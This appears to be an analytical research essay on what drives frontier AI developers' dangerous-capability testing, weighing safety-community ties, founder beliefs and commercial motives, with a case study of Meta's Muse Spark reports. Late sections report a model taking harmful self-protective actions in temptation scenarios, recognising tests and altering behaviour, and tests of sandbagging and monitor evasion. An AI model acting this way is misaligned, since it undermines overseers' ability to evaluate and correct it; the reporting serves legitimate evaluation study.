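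The emails also show belief leading to ties with the safety community. Before OpenAI had a name, Altman suggested five people to govern the lab. One was Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and a major funder of the safety community, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he told Musk, in an email that OpenAI has also published, that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders were therefore discussing a check on releases before they had anything to release or any outside evaluator to suggest one. Founder belief looks like the immediate cause, but the community may have contributed to the idea, since Altman had discussed AI risk with Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser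 only months earlier.

Two later episodes suggest that contact with worried people had limited influence on OpenAI's founders. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, wrote to him that Altman had mentioned Karnofsky's annoyance at the plan for a for-profit company, and that Karnofsky had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. This account is third-hand, but if it is right, a funder tried to use his connection to OpenAI to keep it a non-profit and failed, since OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) also reports an OpenAI employee's testimony that Musk had called him a "jackass" when challenged over AI safety.

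### Why dates can't separate agreement from persuasion

Musk and Altman didn't get their fears from mainstream opinion in the field. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, many prominent AI researchers in November 2015 considered Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction, and one called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Either the safety community persuaded the two founders, or they had unusual dispositions that made them receptive to the idea. These explanations are hard to separate because people with those dispositions are also the most likely to read Bostrom and befriend Amodei.

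Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that this difficulty is very general. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and contagion is the influence that connected people have on each other. In the paper's opening example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, or they may have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, which came from the same taste for thrills that made them both jump. If nobody has measured the taste for thrills, data on friendships and jumps can't show which explanation is right.

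For a founder and a member of the safety community, the unmeasured trait might be a willingness to take strange arguments about the distant future seriously. The proof then works as follows:

1. The trait affects whom people get to know. If the two know each other, the member's level of the trait is a clue to the founder's.
2. The member's worry about AI in 2013 is a clue to the member's level of the trait.
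3. The founder's level of the trait affects how worried the founder is in 2015.

The member's worry in 2013 therefore predicts the founder's worry in 2015 even if the two have never discussed AI. A researcher who saw only the dates would conclude that the worry had spread from the member to the founder.

Recording the founder's earlier opinions doesn't solve the problem, because they reveal the trait only partly, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear. Other researchers had hoped to use one-way ties, such as Musk's to an author whose book he has read. They reasoned that if the follower's behaviour tracks the leader's more closely than the leader's tracks the follower's, the difference must come from influence. But Shalizi and Thomas found the same difference in a simulated network where nobody influenced anybody.

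A researcher could separate the two by measuring everything about the trait that affects either people's ties or their worry. Another approach, which Shalizi and Thomas credit to Elwert and Christakis, uses a third person who is just as similar but can't have had any influence. For Altman, this might be a writer whose temperament is as close to his as Bostrom's is, but whose work he had never read. If Altman's views matched Bostrom's more closely than that writer's, the extra similarity would presumably be due to influence. The comparison would be interesting, but there are too few founders for it to measure influence well.

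The proof applies to statistical data about ties and behaviour, and Shalizi and Thomas accept that detailed knowledge of a case can help. A letter from a founder explaining that a particular argument had changed his mind would be much better evidence than any number of dates. Altman's acknowledgements come closest to that, but in them he doesn't say what he thought before his readers replied.

### The same finding with very different totals

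Suppose the community's existence raises the chance that a developer tests thoroughly from 20% to 60%. Of those 40 percentage points, 30 come from convincing founders that AI is dangerous, and 10 come from later ties, such as advisers who press for particular tests. A researcher compares developers whose founders are equally worried and finds that those with ties to the community are 10 points more likely to test thoroughly.

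The 10 points are a correct estimate of what ties to the safety community add after a founder's beliefs have formed, but they are only a quarter of the community's total influence.

Now suppose that the founders had become worried without any help. Their worry still adds 30 points, but the community gets credit only for the 10 that come from ties. The study would again report 10. If *s* is the share of the founders' worry that the community produced, then

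total effect of the community = 10 + (30 × *s*)

This gives 10 points if the community persuaded nobody, 25 if it produced half the worry, and 40 if it produced all of it. Testing data can't reveal *s*, the share of the worry that the community produced. Going by the documents, *s* is probably higher for Altman than for Musk, and it is unknown for Amodei.

This split also assumes that ties add the same 10 points whatever the founder believes. If advisers get results only when the founder is willing to listen, part of the effect comes from belief and ties together and can't be divided between them.

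Even the 10 could be wrong. Some founders may become worried through their own technical insight, which also makes them better at testing. Among equally worried founders, those without ties to the community would then be more likely to have this insight, and so to test well anyway. Comparing them with founders who have ties would understate how much ties help.

Which total is relevant depends on the decision being made. A funder deciding whether to pay for an adviser or an evaluator needs to know how much ties add if the founder's beliefs stay the same, which is 10 points in the example. Someone judging whether decades of writing, conferences and grants achieved anything needs to know how much less testing there would be if the community had never existed, which could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

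People can easily confuse whether ties to the safety community affect testing with whether the community shaped founders' beliefs. If adjusting for founder belief eliminated the gap in testing between developers, ties would have no separate effect, but the community could still be responsible for most of the testing by shaping founders' beliefs. A large remaining gap would support a separate effect of ties, but it wouldn't show where the founders' beliefs came from.

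### Companies that might not have existed

The 40-point figure is based on the assumption that the same developers would exist with or without the community. That is doubtful for the three with the highest grades for risk assessment. Hassabis found an important early backer at Yudkowsky's conference. Musk and Altman then founded OpenAI largely because they feared what Google and DeepMind would do with advanced AI. Musk's first idea for a name was "Freemind", meant as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". According to The Verge's list of exhibits, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other co-founders, wrote in 2017 that it existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create one. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

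Some people in the community worry that its early efforts started the race to build powerful AI sooner and made it more intense. Others reply that companies would have built the same technology eventually, with less thought for safety. Both are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Thiel's backing mattered to DeepMind, but Hassabis might have found other investors, and Google bought the company only a few years later, so there was demand for what he was building. It is more plausible that the community affected the timing of these companies and their founders' worries than that nobody would have built advanced AI without it.

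Without the safety community, OpenAI and Anthropic might not exist, and then there would be no testing at those companies to compare with what they do in our world. Less testing might not mean more danger, because if the most capable models had arrived ten years later, developers in 2026 would have had few dangerous capabilities to look for. To judge the effect of the community's existence, a researcher would have to compare overall risk in the two worlds, including how soon dangerous models arrive, and not just the share of developers that test. The effect of ties to the community is a narrower question and easier to study, because a researcher can take the existing companies and their founders as given.

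## Could testing or business interest come first, and ties and beliefs follow?

A company's testing or commercial interests may come before its ties to the safety community and its founder's beliefs, although people comparing developers usually assume the opposite order. A company may gain ties because it tests, or lose them because it tests badly. Its commercial position may also determine what its leaders say, or even believe, about extinction. The dates of events are the best evidence of which came first, but they are less conclusive because people often act in anticipation.

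### Testing can create ties

Suppose a developer with no links to the safety community decides to test its next model because a large customer asked it to. Many of the available specialists come from the community, so a year later the company has a contract with METR and a new employee from Apollo Research. A researcher who studies the company at that point may wrongly conclude that these ties led to the testing.

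Something like this may have happened at Meta, which had few links to the community when it brought in Apollo Research and the security company Irregular to work on its tests.

Counting evaluators' contracts as ties makes the problem much worse, because a developer that hires an evaluator to test a model is then recorded as both having a tie and testing. Suppose five of ten developers decide to test for reasons unrelated to the safety community, and four of those five hire an evaluator from that community. All four developers with ties test, compared with one of the six without. The gap is 83 percentage points, even though the ties didn't cause any of the testing.

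The index's risk assessment grades have the same built-in overlap, because outside testing raises them. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI above the other developers in risk assessment partly because OpenAI worked with a variety of outside testers.

Rewards for finding flaws also count towards the grade, and they cause a milder version of the problem. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic pays outsiders up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. Someone from a safety organisation who collects the reward has a link to Anthropic that wouldn't exist without the testing.

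The remedy is to record the ties a developer had before its first dangerous capability test. The best-known ties of the four best-connected developers mostly date from before then. The links through Shane Legg, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn all date from 2021 or earlier, and systematic testing of this kind was rare until about 2022. Dan Hendrycks became xAI's adviser before the company had released a model. Testing can't have created these ties, though it probably created many later ones.

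The date a company decided to test would be a better cut-off than the date of its first test, because companies may hire specialists months before testing. But companies seldom publish the date of that decision, so a cautious researcher could use only the ties that existed when the company was founded.

That would exclude some real influence. An evaluator hired to run a cyber test might notice the model hiding what it is doing and persuade the company to test for that as well. A researcher could check for this by seeing whether the company's in-house tests expanded after the contract into areas the contract didn't cover. That would be evidence that the tie mattered, even though testing came first.

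### Weak testing could destroy ties

Poor testing could also weaken a company's ties to the safety community. Safety staff who think the tests are a sham might resign, outside researchers might criticise the company, and a leader who was once on good terms with both groups might come to resent them. A researcher who studied the company afterwards would find few ties, few tests and a dismissive leader, and might wrongly assume that the leader's beliefs came first.

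Parts of this sequence have happened, but none of the nine developers in the index is a documented example of the whole sequence. At xAI, safety staff left, and the company's overall grade fell from a D in the Winter 2025 edition to an F in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. But Musk didn't become dismissive of the risk, and was still warning a jury about extinction in spring 2026.

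By contrast, Anthropic's leader, Dario Amodei, didn't respond to criticism by playing down the risk. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%, as Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). Amodei then urged developers to slow down, though he may have been planning to do so anyway. Coxon was also complaining about a race towards superintelligence, not about poor tests.

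Mensch is the most likely example of a leader whom critics made more hostile. He says he began speaking about existential risk because of a movement against open-source AI in late 2023. The index can't have provoked him, since it first graded Mistral in July 2026, more than two years after his first known dismissals. The critics he was answering objected to publishing model weights, regardless of what tests the developer had run on them.

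Critics also had little to do with the earliest dismissals of AI's danger, if *What just happened?*, an essay about the safety community's recent past, is right. According to the essay, the community rarely criticised AI companies until recently, and had hardly discussed whether it should before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Zuckerberg had played down the danger by 2016, and Bezos by 2018. The essay is an insider's complaint and may exaggerate the silence, since it mentions exceptions such as an early objection to OpenAI by Scott Alexander.

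A more basic problem is that this explanation only applies to companies that once had ties to the community. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have never had well-known links to it, so the explanation doesn't fit most of the weak-tie developers in the index. It could still matter for a developer such as OpenAI, where many people worried about AI risk have joined and left.

Agreements not to criticise a former employer may hide some cases. Daniel Kokotajlo could speak freely after leaving OpenAI only because he refused to sign one, and the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for actively enforcing one. People who left quietly after an argument about testing would look the same in public records as people who left for a better job.

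To test the idea, a researcher would need dates for the poor tests, the resignations and the first hostile remarks. For example, a leader who mocked the safety community before anyone resigned can't have been reacting to the resignations.

### Who gains by dismissing the danger

A developer that publishes its weights has a commercial reason to hope that nobody finds them dangerous. It can't withdraw them later, so rules based on catastrophic misuse could stop it from publishing them at all.

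By June 2026, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the weights of their most advanced models, according to the Future of Life Institute. The other six developers kept theirs private, though all except Anthropic had released the weights of weaker models.

Openness is also a selling point for Mistral. *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Mensch urged businesses to choose open-source AI and warned that providers of closed models keep their customers' data and compete with them. He therefore has a business reason not to add that open weights might help someone build a weapon.

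Yet Z.ai and DeepSeek have the same business interest in open weights, and Zhang Peng of Z.ai signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, while Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said nothing on the subject. The correlation between releasing open weights and dismissing AI risk therefore comes mostly from Mistral and from Meta's past.

Even at those two companies, the founders' beliefs may have shaped the business. A founder who thinks AI can't cause a catastrophe sees little harm in publishing weights that a worried founder would keep private. Mensch chose openness at the start, so his company's interest in it could have come from beliefs he already held.

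Fear of regulation is a broader motive, because regulation also affects closed developers. In 2022 and 2023 Meta lobbied European officials to limit the duties on general-purpose models and to exempt open-source systems. Google DeepMind also opposed parts of the law, though its chief executive is worried about extinction. Even Mensch said in 2025 that the law was far from ideal but workable, and wasn't Europe's biggest problem.

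### Who gains by warning about it

Many critics think AI companies do better business by warning about AI's dangers than by staying quiet about them. Alexander sorts their accusations into hype, distraction from present harms, and regulatory capture, which means getting rules that protect established companies from competitors.

According to the hype theory, a company that warns its product could kill everyone is also telling customers that the product is extremely powerful. Serazio (2026) makes this case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. If hype were the main reason for the warnings, we'd expect to hear them from the leaders of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, who have as much AI to sell as anyone, but those leaders mostly sound unworried. Constantin reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September 2026 because it fell short of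 the company's safety standards. Cancelling a release would be an expensive way to advertise, even if it impressed some investors.

The most developed version of the distraction theory comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril, its head of journalism, compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953. The tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead point to a spectacular future danger, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

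Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. European Commission documents from 2021 didn't list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, four months after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, the Commission's president repeated its wording and then praised voluntary rules that the industry had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the AI Act. He doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

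OpenAI's conduct gives him some support. In 2023, while Altman was asking the US Senate for licensing, the company lobbied European officials to spare models like GPT-4 from strict duties unless someone adapted them for a risky use. But the AI Act still included special duties for the most advanced models, such as assessing severe risks. If the warnings were meant to keep regulators away from the leading developers, they partly backfired.

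Kayser-Bril also points out that the nuclear industry, which really can cause catastrophes, always played them down. He takes this to show how new the AI companies' trick is. It could equally show that companies don't normally profit from telling people their product might kill them, which would make it more likely that the AI companies are sincere.

Mensch combines the distraction argument with the capture argument. According to Le Monde's *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, in February 2026 he called the extreme risks "science fiction" and described speeches about them as "very deliberately crafted" diversions. He added that the people giving the speeches owned the tools that could sway how others vote. He has a point about their interest, but his company competes with those tools, so the same suspicion applies to him.

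Critics on both the American right and left have made the accusation of capture. On the right, Coulter (2026) argues in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* that AI companies benefit from alarm. On the left, Ahmadzai (2026) accuses corporations in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* of orchestrating a panic to get rules that protect the powerful. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, told companies to stop pretending that their reasons for slowing down were purely altruistic. The critics' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all infer a motive from the same fact, that the companies might gain.

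Lobbying records are better evidence, but they are mixed. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed an Illinois safety bill, SB 315. A trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed the bill. Leading the Future, the political group that OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped found, has raised more than $125 million and opposes rules including compulsory safety testing before release. That opposition is hard to reconcile with the capture theory. Anthropic's record fits the theory better, but we'd also expect it from people who sincerely believe what they say about safety.

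Business interest could explain both warnings and dismissals, so the theory is testable only if it predicts which leaders will warn of dangers and which will dismiss them. One version predicts that leaders of closed, leading developers will warn and leaders of open-weight developers will dismiss. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral fit, and so did Meta while it was publishing its best models. Z.ai doesn't fit, and DeepSeek's silence matches neither prediction. Four or five matches out of nine are weak support, especially since worried founders would choose closed models anyway.

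### Worry that came before the companies

Alexander thinks all three accusations are clearly false. One of his arguments is that people with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who now warn of catastrophe. They share credit for deep learning, the technique behind current AI, with Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion and gives no such warning.

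This is good evidence that people can come to fear AI without a commercial reason. It is weaker evidence about Altman or Amodei, since a chief executive can repeat other people's sincere worries for profit. Hinton is also an imperfect example of an outsider, because he worked at Google until 2023. A direct test would compare survey answers from researchers who work for AI companies with answers from similar researchers who don't. If business interest inflates worry, the company employees should be more worried.

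Alexander's other main argument is that several leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, Amodei as early as 2013. David Krueger, an AI researcher and one of the index's reviewers, similarly told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that these concerns are a publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because they go back decades (proceedings on openparliament.ca). He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

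*AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous*, a post on LessWrong, adds that companies using danger only as marketing wouldn't spend much on safety. But safety work also has commercial uses, such as making models more reliable and helping to recruit researchers, which weakens that argument.

These leaders expressed their worry years before they thought of selling a product, so it is very hard to believe that they invented it to sell one.

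But an early statement shows only what someone thought at the time. Altman's 2015 blog posts can't explain why he sounded more optimistic as OpenAI became a very large business. Fear and commercial ambition evidently coexisted even in June 2015, when he joked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

Leaders can also choose which of their sincere worries to express publicly. In March 2023 an open letter that Musk signed called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, whose companies would have had to stop, didn't sign it. Two months later all three signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which didn't commit them to any action. They may have thought a pause was unworkable. But if a researcher counts only public expressions of concern, signing the statement makes the three look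 as worried as people who were ready to stop training.

Business interest might also change what people sincerely believe. Ball argues that technology companies promoted the myth of brilliant men building machines beyond anyone else's understanding so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". If so, the leaders are sincere, and looking for lies would reveal nothing. Ball also says the industry imposed the extinction story, but he traces the warnings partly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Neither had an AI company, so the industry didn't originate the story, though it may have amplified it.

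Finally, investors can choose founders whose beliefs suit the investors' interests. Suppose 100 people want to start an AI company, and ten of them are sincerely worried about extinction. Investors expect worried founders to attract the best researchers, so they fund eight of those ten but only 18 of the other 90. Worried founders then make up 10% of the applicants but 31% of those funded (8 of 26). Their share rises without anyone lying or changing their mind, even if every worried founder had blogged about the risk before starting a company.

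In this example, founder belief would still affect ties and testing, so it would remain a confounder. But business interest would have determined which founders ended up in charge, based on their beliefs. If investors came to prefer founders who promised speed, the next group of companies would test less, even if no founder had changed their views.

### Dating the dismissals

The same check should apply to leaders who play the danger down. Did they hold that view before they had a reason to?

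| Leader | Early known position | Business at stake by then |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2013: took catastrophe from AI seriously | None; he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics |
| Elon Musk | 2014: AI is potentially very dangerous | Investments in AI companies, but no AI company of his own |
| Sam Altman | Early 2015: AI threatens humanity's existence | OpenAI was still months away |
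| Mark Zuckerberg | 2014: privately wanted Musk to tone down his warnings | Facebook was investing in AI, and he worried about lawmakers |
| Jeff Bezos | 2018: fear of an AI overlord is overhyped | Amazon sold voice assistants and AI services |
| Satya Nadella | 2023: not worried about AGI | Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI |
| Jensen Huang | 2023: has never worried | Nvidia made most of the chips for training AI |
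| Arthur Mensch | Early 2024: existential risk is ill defined | Mistral was already publishing model weights |

The dates are much better evidence that beliefs came before business interests for the worried leaders than for the five who played down the danger. All five already had a business that public fear of AI could hurt, so their dates can't rule out that interest shaped what they said.

The comparison is a little unfair to founders who dismiss AI risk. Someone who fears AI has a reason to write about it before starting a company, but someone who finds the idea silly usually says so only when a journalist asks, and journalists ask people who already run companies. The lack of early dismissals is therefore weak evidence that these founders made up their views later. Mensch worked at DeepMind for three years before he co-founded Mistral in 2023, according to Xpert.Digital, a business news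 site. He must have heard the case for worrying while he was there, and former colleagues may remember what he thought of it.

Zuckerberg's record is more informative because it is longer. His 2016 remark came years before Meta published a large language model, so an interest in open weights can't have created his view, although a general fear of regulation could have. By April 2024 he had softened, while Meta was still publishing the weights of its best models. If his interest in openness had determined what he said, he should have become more dismissive.

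Mensch has mostly become more dismissive of extreme AI risks. In early 2024 he complained that existential risk was ill defined, and in 2026 he called the extreme risks science fiction. Mistral's stake in the argument grew over the same period. When he accused rivals of negligence in September 2026, he was raising money for larger models and expected the next one to close much of the gap with the American leaders. Business interest seems to have influenced at least how he expresses his views. He may also have been reacting to American companies' calls for regulation, which became much louder in the same years.

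### The order of events

These explanations predict different sequences, so a detailed timeline for each developer could rule some of them out.

| Explanation | Order it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Founder belief causes ties and testing | The founder's view, then the company, then ties and tests | The founder's view changes only after the testing does |
| Testing creates ties | A decision to test, then specialist hires and evaluators, then wider links | The ties existed when the company was founded |
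| Weak testing destroys ties | Ties, then poor tests, then departures and criticism, then a hostile leader | The company never had ties, or the leader was hostile first |
| Business interest changes what leaders say | A commercial change, then new public statements, with private views unchanged | Private emails change at the same time as public statements, or earlier |
| Business interest changes what leaders believe | A commercial change, then new private and public views, then changes in ties and testing | The new view appears before anyone expected the commercial change |
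| Investors select founders by belief | The founder's view, then funding, then ties and tests | Investors fund worried and unworried founders equally often |

Investors' selection of founders produces almost the same order of events as founder belief acting alone, so researchers can't tell the two apart using only dates from funded companies. They would also need to know about the founders who failed to raise money, few of whom leave records.

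Studying a developer's switch from open to closed weights would help assess the other commercial explanations, because the date is public and the company's interests change sharply. If the same leader began to warn of catastrophe a few months after the switch, with no alarming test result in between, business interest would be the most likely cause. Meta has made this switch, but it replaced the head of its AI work at around the same time.

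## What does Meta's change of AI leadership in 2025 show?

In June 2025 Meta put its AI work under Alexandr Wang, who had recently co-written a paper on the dangers of superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who thought fears of extinction were absurd, announced in November that he was leaving. Of the developers in the index, Meta comes closest to a before-and-after test of leadership within one company. It disclosed far more testing after the change than just before it, but the increase is smaller when measured from its 2024 model.

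### Human trials under unworried leaders

Mark Zuckerberg and LeCun were playing down existential risk when Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Even so, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, describes two trials that tested whether it helped people do harm.

In the cyber trial, 62 volunteers from inside the company, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted a simulated hacking challenge using only the internet. They then attempted a different challenge of similar difficulty using both the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. Neither experts nor novices got significantly further with the model. Everyone used it on the second attempt, when practice should have helped, so the lack of improvement is fairly convincing, unless people were tired by then.

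In the weapons trial, pairs of people with little or moderate scientific training spent six hours planning a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3, connected to web search, scientific papers and a tool for running code. Specialists scored the plans, and the pairs with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher. The trial covered only planning, so it couldn't show whether the model would help someone in a laboratory.

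Unworried leaders evidently do sometimes test. Trials with people are among the most expensive tests a developer can run, and Meta under Wang disclosed none for the model graded in the 2026 index. LeCun was sceptical mostly about machines that outwit people, and Zuckerberg thought the worry about bioweapons had some merit. Meta was also about to publish weights it could never withdraw. It reported no comparable study of whether Llama 3 could escape human control, the test those two leaders would have had least reason to want.

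Meta published its first frontier safety framework in February 2025, four months before Wang arrived. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta released Llama 4 in April. In the model card, it described in general terms how it had tested whether the models could help with either kind of attack, and it concluded that they didn't plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks. It gave no scores and described no human trial.

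Meta disclosed less about Llama 4 than about Llama 3, though Zuckerberg and LeCun held the same jobs at both releases. Their beliefs are a poor explanation for the drop, and LeCun didn't run the product group that built Llama. Meta may have been in a hurry, or it may have run tests it didn't write up.

### Wang's views and connections

Zuckerberg seems to have hired Wang to get better models. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) calls the Llama 4 release disastrous and says it spurred Zuckerberg to rebuild the entire AI organisation. It describes Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, the data company Wang had founded, as a way to poach Wang and the best people from Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very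 bad in financial terms".

Zuckerberg's motive for hiring Wang matters because Fee and colleagues object that boards pick leaders whose policies they already want. If Zuckerberg had hired Wang to make Meta more careful, Zuckerberg's change of mind would be the real cause of any new testing. A hire meant to fix a weak model is closer to random with respect to safety. But Zuckerberg also hired much of a safety lab at the same time, presumably knowingly.

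Wang was worried before he took the job. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. They argued that a country close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals, who could sabotage the project, and that the prospect of sabotage could deter a reckless race. They also wanted governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists. These are national security concerns, but the paper also treats loss of control as a real danger.

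Wang has since become blunter. In a November 2026 essay, reported in The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026), he called the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis a turning point. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraints, and wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He had been at Meta for 17 months by then, so the 2025 paper is better evidence of what he believed when he took over.

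Wang also brought connections to the safety community. Hendrycks had become an adviser to Scale AI in late 2024. Earlier that year, his centre and Scale had produced WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or mount cyberattacks. Wang was an author, as were Summer Yue, the contact for Meta's safety report of April 2026, and Nathaniel Li, a joint first author and the contact for the July report. Yue came from Scale, a commercial company, so her link to the community is more through joint work than membership.

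Dawn Song, a later recruit, has closer links to the AI safety community. She supervised Hendrycks's doctorate and signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Meta named her vice-president of AI research in June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*), too late for those links to explain the April report.

If Li and Yue count as ties, Meta joins the developers with ties, and those developers are exactly the ones that scored above an F for risk assessment in the index. But Meta gained those ties along with a worried head of AI, so the cleaner split doesn't help to separate the effect of ties from the effect of a leader's worry.

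### What Meta tested after the change

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's laboratory, on 8 April 2026. On the same day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) announced a revised safety framework with a new section on loss of control.

The revision gave Wang's views formal influence over release decisions. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign each model a risk level before safeguards are applied, and the chief AI officer approves the release. The person who leads the model's development therefore also decides whether it is safe enough, with oversight from the board. Meta also promised to report on its tests of each new frontier model, whether or not it published the weights.

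Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, runs to more than 150 pages. In it, Meta said it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the unprotected model "high risk". Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a virology troubleshooting test, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and did much better than human experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Meta then added refusals and user monitoring, and rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". The protected model refused 98% of the dangerous requests in one biology test.

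Two details qualify the finding. On Meta's private test of practical obstacles to a biological attack, Muse Spark scored 50% and an unnamed open-weight model scored 56%, so a determined attacker may already have had access to a model that was just as useful. Meta also put off a full assessment of help with *novel* biological weapons until a later release.

Muse Spark was weaker at hacking. It solved 65.4% of the Cybench puzzles, against 93% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Irregular, which had only just begun working with Meta, got a similar result. Its *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved four of six hard or expert-level tasks at least once but could not complete a full attack.

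To assess the risk of loss of control, Meta tested whether Muse Spark could speed up AI development beyond people's ability to evaluate it, whether it would deliberately fail dangerous capability tests, and whether it could evade automated monitoring. It also looked for signs that the model was inclined to do these things. Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower", mainly because the model lacked the necessary abilities. But in scenarios designed to prompt a model to protect itself or its goals, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

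Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had observed. That makes good behaviour harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. Meta followed this up and found that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. None of those three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to release. Meta deserves credit for publishing an outsider's unflattering result, and the Llama 4 model card contains nothing similar.

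### The later Muse models

Meta's risk findings changed across its next models while its AI leader stayed the same. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta again couldn't rule out high chemical and biological risk from a version of Muse Spark before safeguards. By July 2026, it could no longer rule out high cyber risk without safeguards for Muse Spark 1.1, which solved 92.9% of the Cybench puzzles (*Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, 2026).

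The model was still poor at longer attacks, succeeding in 0.5% of attempts at Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5. Meta was also giving outside developers access to the model through their own software for the first time, and treated that as a reason for a stricter assessment.

Harmful actions in the temptation scenarios fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. Better training could explain the fall, or the model may have learned to recognise a well-known public test.

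In October Meta resumed publishing model weights. Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta said the model met its framework's thresholds for release, put detailed results in a model card and promised a full report soon. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons.

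| Model | Main disclosures on weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of control | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Two human trials found no significant help | No comparable study | Open |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | General descriptions of tests, no scores | No comparable study | Open |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | High chemical and biological risk before safeguards | Moderate or lower | Closed |
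| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | Possible high cyber risk as well | Moderate or lower | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Met thresholds for release | No separate rating in the announcement | Open |

The October release is a harder test of Meta's caution than the closed releases because anyone who downloads the weights can try to train away the model's refusals, and Meta can't monitor what they do. Meta had skipped tests of malicious retraining for the first Muse Spark because users didn't have the weights. To adequately justify releasing the open model, Meta would need those tests or strong evidence that equally useful models were already available.

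### Too many changes in one year

Meta gained new ties and new staff when Wang joined. Between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, its models also became much more capable, Meta stopped publishing the weights of its best ones, and California began requiring disclosure. Each of these could have led to more testing without any change in belief.

| Possible cause | What it predicts for Llama 3 and 4 | What it predicts for the Muse models |
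|---|---|---|
| Wang's beliefs | Little testing for loss of control | Such tests appear and continue even where no law or customer asks for them |
| New ties and staff | Tests that Meta's existing staff knew how to run | Tests resemble the newcomers' earlier work, and shrink if the newcomers leave |
| Model capability | Simpler tests for weaker models | Testing deepens in each field as the model improves |
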